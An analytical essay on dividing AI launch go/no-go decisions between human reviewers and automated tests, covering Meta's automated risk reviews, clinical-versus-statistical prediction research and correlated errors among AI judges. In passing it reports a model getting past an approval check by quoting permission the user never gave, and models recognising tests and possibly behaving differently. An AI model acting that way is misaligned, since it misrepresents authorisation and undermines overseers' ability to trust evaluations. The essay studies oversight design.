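# When human review should override automated analysis in AI launch and first-of-kind deployment decisions

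## How AI launch decisions are made and what is automated

A go/no-go decision is the decision to release or hold back an AI model, product or feature at a set point. Much of the evidence for these decisions now comes from automated analysis. This includes tests, statistical comparisons and AI reviewers that score a release or flag its risks without a person judging the case. In human review, people with the authority to change the outcome examine the particular case. The two often agree, but the decision becomes difficult when the test scores are good and some reviewers are uneasy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced this in April 2025 with an update to its GPT-4o model, which it launched and began to withdraw three days later.

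Human review, by definition, is done by someone with the authority to act on the evidence. An expert tester who reports that a model feels wrong, but whose report nobody has to follow, is supplying evidence rather than reviewing.

### The steps of a launch

Companies differ in the details, and some steps overlap or repeat, but a launch at a large developer runs in roughly the following order.

A launch decision begins with a candidate model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company produces one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training software makes highly scored kinds of answer more likely. Staff choose the signals and their weights. They test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into a single model. Anthropic tests several snapshots saved during training and,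 according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, judges risk from both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous task may look less able than it is.

Next come automated tests, in which software gives the model questions and marks its answers. People write the questions, set the pass marks and decide which results can stop a launch. In spring 2025, OpenAI allowed tests for misuse by malicious users to block a release, but used tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress.

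The most important pass marks are capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) identifies Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

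A test score alone is rarely enough to establish whether a model has crossed such a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a test result can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. Staff therefore also consider expert opinion and outside evaluations and make what the company calls a "holistic judgment". For two long virology tasks, Anthropic had set 0.80 as the score worth noting. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and the company concluded only that the model may have crossed its threshold for help with known weapons. Anthropic also plans to drop a test on evading DNA screening because its staff doubt that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory.

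An automated behavioral audit covers more than a fixed set of questions, which tests only what its writers thought to ask. In the audit, an investigator model probes another AI model in simulated situations, and a judge model scores the transcripts. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. The investigator sets up the situation, plays the user, invents the results of tool use and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. The judge scores each transcript on several dozen dimensions, including fraud, flattery and attempts to get around human approval. An older model, Claude Mythos 5, served as judge and as one of the two investigators. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models with each other, and it lists gaps in the audit's coverage, including very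 long tasks and languages other than English.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also weakens audits because it may change how the model behaves. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) highlighted a figure Anthropic had published for the later Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked that recognition to a concrete choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticized Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the recognition changed the model's behavior.

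Red teaming, in which people or models deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, is one of the places where specialists work with the model directly. Anthropic had experts in biology and chemistry work through weapons scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Human evidence can therefore be noisy too, but Anthropic still calls its automated biology tests "necessary but not sufficient" and relies on the red teamers for the rest. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates red teaming, which attacks particular safeguards, from expert probing, in which specialists try realistic tasks of their own and report how much the model helped. OpenAI's model designers also spend time with each candidate model in what they call "vibe checks", looking for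 problems that might not show up in the numbers.

If the candidate passes, a small share of users gets it. In an A/B test, software gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares thumbs-up ratings, stated preferences and patterns of use. People choose what to measure, and the trial reveals little about other behavior. A company's own staff can also serve as trial users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. This use exposed new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, and the company paused access and built new tests from those failures. At Anthropic, automated monitoring of internal use caught Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions checked. In one of these cases, the model got past an approval check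 by quoting permission that the user had never written.

The results then go into a written risk assessment. OpenAI's governance framework calls for a documented justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses each danger separately. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it covers threat modeling, threshold assessments and outside testing before reaching a conclusion. The most demanding form of risk assessment is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as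 they are in those industries.

AI models have also begun to check the documents. Before publishing the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented those discussions. Its review described the draft as accurate but listed several omissions, including two further observations from outside testers. Anthropic's staff, who call the exercise experimental, answered each point and published the exchange.

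People at the top of the company still make the launch decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The committee has twice formally requested that models be delayed, its chair, Zico Kolter, said in courtroom testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring.

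Developers seldom approve a model for every use and every user at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment, so a model can face several go/no-go decisions before its public release. Access can also differ by user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Automated monitoring continues after release, and people decide whether its findings justify pulling back the release.

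### Four degrees of automation

"Automated review" can mean very different divisions of labor, and arguments about it go wrong when the parties have different ones in mind. Four degrees cover most of the range:

1. The machine gathers evidence. Software runs the tests and people draw the conclusion, as with Anthropic's behavioral audit.
2. The machine recommends. It produces a provisional verdict, and nothing happens until a person accepts or rejects it.
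3. The machine decides unless the case is escalated. Escalation means sending a case from the automated route to human reviewers. Whatever triggers it, whether a score, a questionnaire or a worried employee, determines which cases a person ever sees. Meta's Risk Review, a program for checking product changes, works along these lines.
4. The machine decides alone. A release that passes goes out, a release that fails stays in, and nobody has the standing to object.

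The step from automated recommendation to automated decision can be smaller than it looks because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should have questioned it. A manager who approves every green result in a few seconds has formal authority over the decision but never changes the outcome. For their most capable models, OpenAI and Anthropic describe a role for automation somewhere between gathering evidence and recommending a decision. Smaller releases get less attention. When OpenAI updates a model, it allows for "lighter-touch" evaluations to find out whether more safeguards or a revised report are needed.

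### Veto and waiver

An override is a human decision that sets aside the automated verdict. It can be a veto, which stops a launch that the automated analysis cleared, or a waiver, which allows a launch that the analysis or a rule would have blocked.

The same executive may hold both the veto and the waiver, but the two powers carry different risks. A mistaken veto delays a useful product and costs the company money, while a mistaken waiver exposes the public to a danger that somebody had already flagged. Deadlines and competition push companies toward launching, which makes a bad waiver more tempting than a bad veto. Evidence for one power also doesn't justify the other. If experts notice faults that tests miss, that is a reason to let them stop a launch, but not to let anyone ship a model that failed. Rules can therefore grant one power without the other. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI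 committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good, which strengthens the veto but does not change the waiver.

Waivers are also harder to spot, because people can explain a warning away without formally overruling it. On a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appeared to be saturated, meaning that models score so high on it that it no longer separates safe from dangerous ability. These are sound reasons, and Anthropic published them, but a company in a hurry could give the same ones. Companies can also use their discretion to be more cautious. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this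 out, even without direct evidence.

### First-of-kind deployments

Automated analysis works best when a release resembles earlier ones. A first-of-kind deployment is new enough that past releases provide little evidence about its risks, and it can be new in three ways.

A launch can involve a new capability, a new use, a new setting, or all three. The capability is new if, for example, a company's earlier models lost track of a laboratory project after a day and its latest can plan and run one for a month. The use is new if a company takes a model that has drafted office email for two years and sells it, unchanged, to sort emergency calls by urgency. The setting is new if a health chatbot that nurses have used in city hospitals goes to villages where patients will consult it alone, in a language its tests barely cover. Users can also start using a model in new ways on their own. In 2025,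 OpenAI observed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before.

The underlying difficulty is choosing a reference class, meaning past cases similar enough to the present one to estimate its risk from. A car insurer cannot know whether a particular young driver will crash, so it looks at the records of thousands of young drivers. An AI company that has released forty routine updates and had to withdraw one might likewise put the risk for the next at about one in forty. The emergency-call product could count as update forty-one, since the model is unchanged, or as the first member of a class with no record at all. The forty results cannot be used to decide which is right. Even a suitable class provides limited evidence about rare disasters, because forty launches without serious harm are statistically compatible with a true rate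 of serious harm of up to about 7%.

Developers do reason this way about their most serious risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the models it covers. Misalignment is a tendency to act against the intentions of a model's developers or users. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, in which case the earlier models would be the wrong class to compare them with.

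### Three positions

Proposals for dividing launch reviews between people and machines fall into three groups. The first would have machines handle most reviews and escalate exceptions to people. The second would reserve new and irreversible decisions for human judgment, even when the automated scores are good. Supporters of the third also distrust the company's own decision-makers, and would bind them with fixed rules or require outside approval.

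## The case for automating most launch reviews

Large technology companies change their products far more often than they release new AI models. Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Even 20,000 a year would mean 80 every working day. People who favor automating most reviews argue that human reviewers cannot think hard about so many cases, and that most cases don't need it. Software can apply the same standard to every case, however many there are. It can also check a product while engineers are still writing the code, when changes are easy to make. If software clears the routine cases, experts have more time for hard or unfamiliar ones.

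### The privacy reviews Meta has to carry out

Meta's program is the best-known example, and it began as a legal duty. A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required the company, then called Facebook, to run a privacy program covering the risks of its current and future products (FTC, 2024). In 2019 the US government accused Facebook in court of breaking that order, in part by misleading users about how much control they had over their data. The company agreed to a $5 billion fine and to what Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, called a fundamental shift in its approach to privacy. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020, according to *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (Protti, 2020).

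The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Facebook to assess any new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it. The company must consider the risks to users' information, the safeguards against them and whether users get enough notice, then record the outcome, such as approval, approval with conditions or rejection. If the risk is material, it must write a longer report that includes any safeguards it knew about but did not adopt, and its reasons. The order's examples of material risk include a completely new product, a product for minors and one that uses health or financial information. Every quarter, a compliance officer sends these reports and a list of all other privacy decisions to an independent assessor. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify that the company is complying, which exposes him personally to civil and criminal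 penalties, according to an FTC fact sheet.

Every change therefore needs a review, but only the riskier ones need a detailed report. The clause on reviews does not require a person to do them. The order also requires the company to adjust its program in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods". A supporter of automation can reasonably argue that using software is one way to meet this duty, since it makes reviewing every small change practical.

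In 2023 the FTC proposed a much stricter rule that would have barred Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program had no material gaps. The legal commentary *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023) criticized the proposal for making the assessor "the master of all new launches".

### The 2025 change and its critics

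Until 2025, people did almost all of the reviews at Meta, and an update could not go out to billions of users until risk assessors approved it. In May of that year, the US broadcaster NPR, citing internal documents, reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team must verify that it has met the requirements before it launches. People still review some projects, including ones with new risks, but no longer by default, and the product team decides which ones.

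The documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and the spread of falsehoods. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to become experts, since Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He thought automation could streamline the reviews but would lower their quality if Meta pushed it too far. A former executive, who spoke anonymously, expected faster launches with less scrutiny to create higher risks. A current employee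 close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible" because the reviewers provided a human view of how things could go wrong. Another former employee doubted that speed was in Meta's interest, because outside scrutiny of its launches often finds problems the company should have taken more seriously.

Meta answered that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it audited the automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. In a statement to Fortune, quoted by Burleigh (2025) in *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*, the company gave "consistency and predictability" as the benefits of the technology. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, agreed that a company wanting both speed and quality would have to rely more on AI, since people can review only so much,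 but she also wanted people to check the systems.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account more directly, telling the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said staff had identified which parts of their decisions they could write down in advance and had software apply those parts. His example was a set of human-written rules on deleting data, which software would apply to a new product before a final human review. People handle cases that the software flags or the rules don't cover. But Sherman also confirmed that teams would submit a questionnaire and receive an instant decision.

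Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a decision. People at Meta decide the rules, but according to NPR, if a project passes the automated review and its team doesn't ask for a manual one, nobody outside the team judges that project before launch. The audits may catch a bad approval, but only after users have the product. Sherman's reply also doesn't refute Krieger's point about incentives, because software can apply a sound rule perfectly and still reach the wrong result if the team has described a risky feature as routine.

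### What has changed since

In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. In a memo to staff quoted in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, Protti described a move from "bespoke, manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process" and wrote that "we don't need as many roles". This weakens the argument that automation frees experts for harder work, because Meta used at least part of the saving to reduce its staff. The remaining experts may still spend longer on each hard case than before, but automation alone doesn't ensure that.

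Meta gave its fullest defense in March 2026, in Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. By then it was expanding its privacy review into a Risk Review that also covers safety, security and legal requirements. Protti wrote that experts had often spent hours gathering information and completing standard forms before a review could start. AI now fills in key documents, finds the requirements that apply and scans proposals for possible problems or gaps in the code before a product reaches testing. It also helps staff follow changes in hundreds of data protection laws worldwide.

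According to Protti, AI does "a first pass" in most cases, while experts double-check its accuracy, oversee the system and concentrate on the newest and most consequential problems. The aim is a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback". Protti calls the results clear but gives no error rates for the old process or the new one. It is also unclear whether experts double-check every case or only a sample, which would provide very different levels of protection.

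Meta has since described a way to rely less on reviews. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, October 2026) presents privacy controls that operate at the point where software accesses data. They are meant to keep a privacy requirement in force as data moves through the company's many systems. This could answer part of Krieger's objection, since these controls depend less on how a product team fills in a form.

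### Reviewing more code and more models

AI has given reviewers more work. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that the amount of code in each change submitted by a person at the company grew by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth. Over the same period, the share of changes that got a timely review fell.

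Meta's response was RADAR, a system that reviews low-risk code changes automatically. It sorts changes by author and source and removes ineligible ones. Simple rules and a machine-learned risk score screen the rest, a language model reviews the code, and a final set of fixed checks runs before the change is merged. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. RADAR-reviewed changes were later reversed a third as often as other changes and had one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

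RADAR would have a better record than human reviewers even if it reviewed no more carefully, because it only takes changes that already seem safe. A fair comparison would send eligible changes at random to RADAR or to a human reviewer. Still, Nagappan's figures are good evidence that a company can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause trouble, and there is little reason to make those wait for a person. People choose how large to make this group. Meta at first admitted only the changes in the lowest quarter of risk scores, then raised the limit to the lowest half, which brought the approval rate to about 60%.

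AI developers face a similar problem with models. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that advances in reasoning allowed it to improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had therefore built a growing set of automated tests that could keep up. It also kept expert-led "deep dives" to make sure those tests were measuring the right things.

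Meta sends its experts the difficult cases, while OpenAI's experts examine the test itself in a deep dive. This can be an efficient use of scarce experts, because correcting one faulty test improves the evidence on every later model tested with it. But it leaves a gap if a model causes trouble that no test covers. OpenAI's change was also more modest than Meta's, in that it automated more of the evidence but left the launch decision with people.

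### Formulas against experts

The research behind this position is much older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. In clinical prediction an expert judges the facts, while in statistical prediction a formula or table combines them. By then about 20 studies had compared the two methods, and the statistical one had done at least as well in every study, according to Grove and Meehl's 1996 paper, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

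The formulas were often crude. In a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees, the sociologist Burgess listed 21 facts about each offender, such as age and previous offenses, and counted how many were favorable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, college counselors predicted new students' grades after reading their files and interviewing them. A formula that used only an aptitude test and high school grades predicted women's grades as well as the counselors did, and men's grades better.

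*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest test of Meehl's conclusion, combined the results of studies on human health and behavior. Grove and Meehl report that the analysis covered 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, on subjects including medical diagnosis, parole violations and bankruptcy. Both methods had to make predictions about the same cases. The formula never had information that the experts lacked, and in most studies the experts had more. A study counted as a win for either method only if its advantage was at least roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time.

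By that standard, 64 studies favored the formula, 64 were about even and 8 favored the experts. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and training and experience made little difference to the experts' performance. A 10% advantage is modest, and nearly half the studies were ties. But as Grove and Meehl note, the formula is usually cheaper, so a tie is a reason to use it. The savings matter a great deal to a company with tens of thousands of cases.

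In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) compared predictions in five tasks and found that a formula could predict better than human judges even when nobody had tuned it. The table gives the correlation between the predictions and the results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A "model of the judge" is a formula fitted to a judge's own predictions, so it copies the weight the judge tends to give each fact. The "random weights" were random except that people decided whether each fact should count for or against.

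| Task | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling neurosis from psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

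The judges came last, or tied for last, in every row. The comparison with the Oregon admissions committee covers only 23 students, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain, but the other tasks show the same pattern. The random weights produced the most surprising result. If they do about as well as a copy of the expert's own weights, the expert's skill can't lie mainly in weighing the facts against each other.

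Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts to look at and at judging them one by one, but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated particular features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula using their ratings of the features did.

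This suggests having people judge each factor and a formula combine their judgments, rather than giving easy cases to machines and hard ones to people. Dawes's example is a 1974 dispute over which bullets the Denver police should use. Hammond and Adelman first asked policymakers what mattered to them, which was stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these three factors, which the researchers weighted equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the standard one and less risk of injury, and the city council accepted it. A launch review could work in the same way, with experts rating each risk and a formula combining the ratings. Meta's questionnaire instead relies for its facts on the product team, which has a stake in the result.

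### Why consistency can beat expertise

Part of the formula's advantage is that it gives identical cases the same answer. Suppose 100 product teams each propose a chatbot that remembers what users say about their health, and the proposals are identical in every way that matters. Two experienced reviewers, Ana and Ben, take 50 each. Ana requires a consent screen in 45 cases and Ben in 30. Together they have made 25 mistakes if the screen is necessary and 75 if it is not, so they must be wrong at least 25 times, however much they know.

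A rule that always requires the screen is wrong either 0 or 100 times. If there is a 90% chance that the screen is necessary, the rule makes 10 mistakes on average, while Ana and Ben make 30. The rule does better on average whenever the screen is more likely than not to be necessary, and writing it doesn't require knowing more than Ana or Ben.

The same effect appears in correlations like Dawes's. If an expert follows a sound policy but departs from it at random from case to case, then

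accuracy of the judgments = accuracy of the policy × √reliability

where reliability is the correlation between the expert's judgments of the same cases on two occasions. Suppose the policy would correlate .50 with the results if the expert applied it perfectly, and the reliability is .64. The actual judgments then correlate only .50 × .80 = .40. A cruder rule with a correlation of .45 would beat the expert, even though the expert's policy is better. A formula that copies an expert gives up some breadth and flexibility in return for this reliability, as *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) acknowledges.

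Consistency can also hide mistakes. When Ana and Ben disagree, a manager who compares their files can see that something is wrong. A bad rule produces no disagreement, so it can fail in all 100 cases without anyone noticing. It is easier to fix once somebody finds it, so a company that automates its reviews also needs audits by people who are free to question the rule.

An AI reviewer doesn't automatically have the advantage of a formula. Grove and Meehl counted a method as mechanical only if it gave exactly reproducible predictions. The prewritten rules Sherman described would qualify. A language model may assess the same product differently when a team rewords its proposal, which would give it some of Ben's problem. A company can test for this by submitting the same case in different wordings.

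### Repeated decisions with known outcomes

Grove and colleagues could compare experts with formulas because the studies covered many similar cases and later recorded the outcomes, such as whether a parolee broke the rules or a firm went bankrupt. Routine product changes are a reasonable match, since a company makes thousands of them and can see afterward which ones led to complaints or rollbacks, but a first-of-kind deployment has no such record.

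Supporters of automation generally accept this limit. Sherman confined the new process to questions that don't need a "nuanced discussion", and Protti reserves the most novel cases for experts. Meehl also allowed a person to overrule the formula after learning a rare and decisive fact, such as a broken leg.

Dawes conceded less to critics. When they suggested that experts might be better at predicting important results in the distant future, he replied that the critics had had 25 years to produce an example and had not done so. He also argued that a simple formula can help even when nobody can measure the result. A university that hopes to admit students who will flourish over a whole career could not check its choices for 20 years, but it can still add up applicants' test scores, grades and letters of recommendation. This works only if people know which facts matter and whether each one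 is a good or a bad sign. The developers of a first-of-kind product may not know that yet, and they have no past results to reveal a mistake in the formula.

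## The case for reserving new and irreversible decisions for people

Some AI launches have no precedent, and some can cause irreversible harm. Supporters of human review want people to decide these launches even when the automated scores are good, though they are mostly content to leave routine updates to software. They give six main arguments, which differ in strength and do not all support the same kind of rule.

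### Launches without a track record

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book began the comparison between experts and formulas, also gave the standard example of when to set a formula aside. Suppose a sociologist has an equation that uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the movies tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. A sensible sociologist would discard the 90% estimate, because the equation applies only to people who can get to a movie theater.

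A new product can be a broken leg in this sense. When the office-email model goes on sale for sorting emergency calls, its record with email is clearly a poor guide. A broken leg moves the estimate close to zero, though, while a new use leaves the reviewer with no estimate. A reviewer who only feels uneasy about a model is in an even weaker position, because nobody can check the feeling the way a doctor can check a fracture.

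The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised in 1949 that people should estimate a probability from the narrowest class of cases with reliable statistics. For a first-of-kind deployment, the narrow classes are empty and the wide ones yield conflicting estimates. In the 1940s, the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to any use of class statistics to predict what an individual will do. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. As a general rule, this argument would rule out insurance and much of medicine, and the many studies in which formulas matched or beat experts are strong evidence against it. It is much more convincing when no suitable class exists, as in a first-of-kind deployment.

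A developer can try to make up for the missing history with tests, but a clean set of tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each use of a model has the same chance p of a serious failure, and n independent trials produce no failures. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on p is the value that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

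n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it back to 1975 in the medical literature and notes that regulators expect companies to use it when a suspected side effect has not appeared in their trials.

Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in its audit of Claude Mythos 5.1. If a fault had appeared in none of them, and the sessions were independent, its rate could still be as high as 3/4,100, or about 730 failures in a million uses. The true limit would be higher because two investigator models each worked through the same conversation scenarios, so the sessions were not fully independent. If both sessions on a scenario always had the same result, there would be only about 2,100 independent trials, and the limit would rise to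 about 1,430 failures in a million.

The sampling is a more serious problem than the arithmetic. Anthropic chose scenarios it thought were telling or dangerous, so they do not represent real use. If the scenarios leave out a kind of use, n is zero for that use and the rule gives no limit. Anthropic also acknowledges that some behaviors are too rare to characterize with any feasible number of sessions, and it regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioral tests.

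Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly address the problem of scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They point out that tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. For each test query, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer rather than checking a single answer. This probability can be above zero even for a query that the model nearly always refuses. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and look at the ten highest scores. The top score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they can extend the line to estimate the top score in a much larger deployment.

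When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This improves on the rule of three because even a test without failures can provide a warning. However, the method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, and the developer of a first-of-kind product has little basis for that assumption.

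### Harms outside the test

Researchers who find no side effects in a drug trial have to ask how hard they looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which advises people who combine the results of medical studies, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. It also warns against using a general quality-of-life scale instead of a detailed safety evaluation. Thumbs-up ratings for a chatbot have much the same weakness. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on OpenAI's tests of a 2026 model, the blogger thezvi worried that good results on the things people mark might not carry over to things they did not know to look for.

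In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, make this argument against Meta's automated reviews. They argue that a reviewer has to understand a product's data, algorithm and security, and also consider who will use it, who else it will affect, what unexpected uses people will find and which social norms it may break. One of their examples is the Meta AI chatbot, which published users' questions on a public feed, including questions about rashes, their gender and their legal cases. Many users did not realize that strangers could read their questions, and a test of whether the feed worked would not have caught this problem.

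They also argue that AI cannot identify new risks because it is "essentially a pattern-recognition and pattern-replication tool". An AI reviewer trained on Meta's past decisions would learn how much risk Meta was willing to accept. If people had approved chatbots that held sexual conversations with children, the reviewer would treat similar products as acceptable.

The warning about past decisions is sound, at least for a system trained on them, but the claim that AI cannot identify new risks is harder to defend. Anthropic's audit includes exploratory scenarios in which one model tries to draw surprising behavior, harmful or not, out of another. These scenarios give AI reviewers a way to come across some new risks, though they do not prove that AI reviewers can foresee them.

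Human reviewers can also approve harmful policies. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji report that an internal policy allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and that the company's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. The case for human review is therefore weaker than EPIC suggests, but people are still needed because a score reflects only the harms its designers chose to measure. Someone has to look for other harms and have the authority to stop a launch over one that hasn't been quantified.

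### Reviewers that miss the same faults

A company can add a second AI reviewer to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10% of faults and their errors are independent, both miss only 10% × 10% = 1%. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second adds nothing and 10% still get through. Between these extremes,

share of faults that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each reviewer and r is the correlation between their errors.

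*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) explains that models from one family often share training data, biases and gaps in knowledge. A judge model may therefore give a high mark to a medical text containing an error that the whole family fails to recognize. The audit of Mythos 5.1 carries this risk because the judge was another Claude model.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.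 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. These shared errors matter when one model judges another's answers, because Kim and colleagues show that the judge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of judges gains from its size. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was .39, and a standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

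9 / (1 + 8 × .39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The highest correlation, .60, was between models from Anthropic and Google, and asking all the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

These correlations come from a language task, so they may not hold for launch reviews. The table uses them to illustrate the effect of adding a second reviewer to an AI reviewer that misses 10% of faults.

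| Second reviewer | Misses alone | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI with independent errors | 10% | 1% |
| AI with a correlation of .39 | 10% | 4.5% |
| AI with a correlation of .60 | 10% | 6.4% |
| AI with identical errors | 10% | 10% |
| Person with independent errors | 30% | 3% |

The person in the last row is three times as likely to miss a fault as the AI, yet adds more protection than a second AI whose errors correlate with the first's at .39. Human reviewers can therefore be worth having even if they are less accurate than the AI. This holds only if either reviewer can stop the launch. If the person can also overrule the AI's objections, any fault the person misses can get through, and the combined miss rate rises from 3% to 30%. This is a reason to let people block a launch, but also a reason not to let them approve one over the AI's objections.

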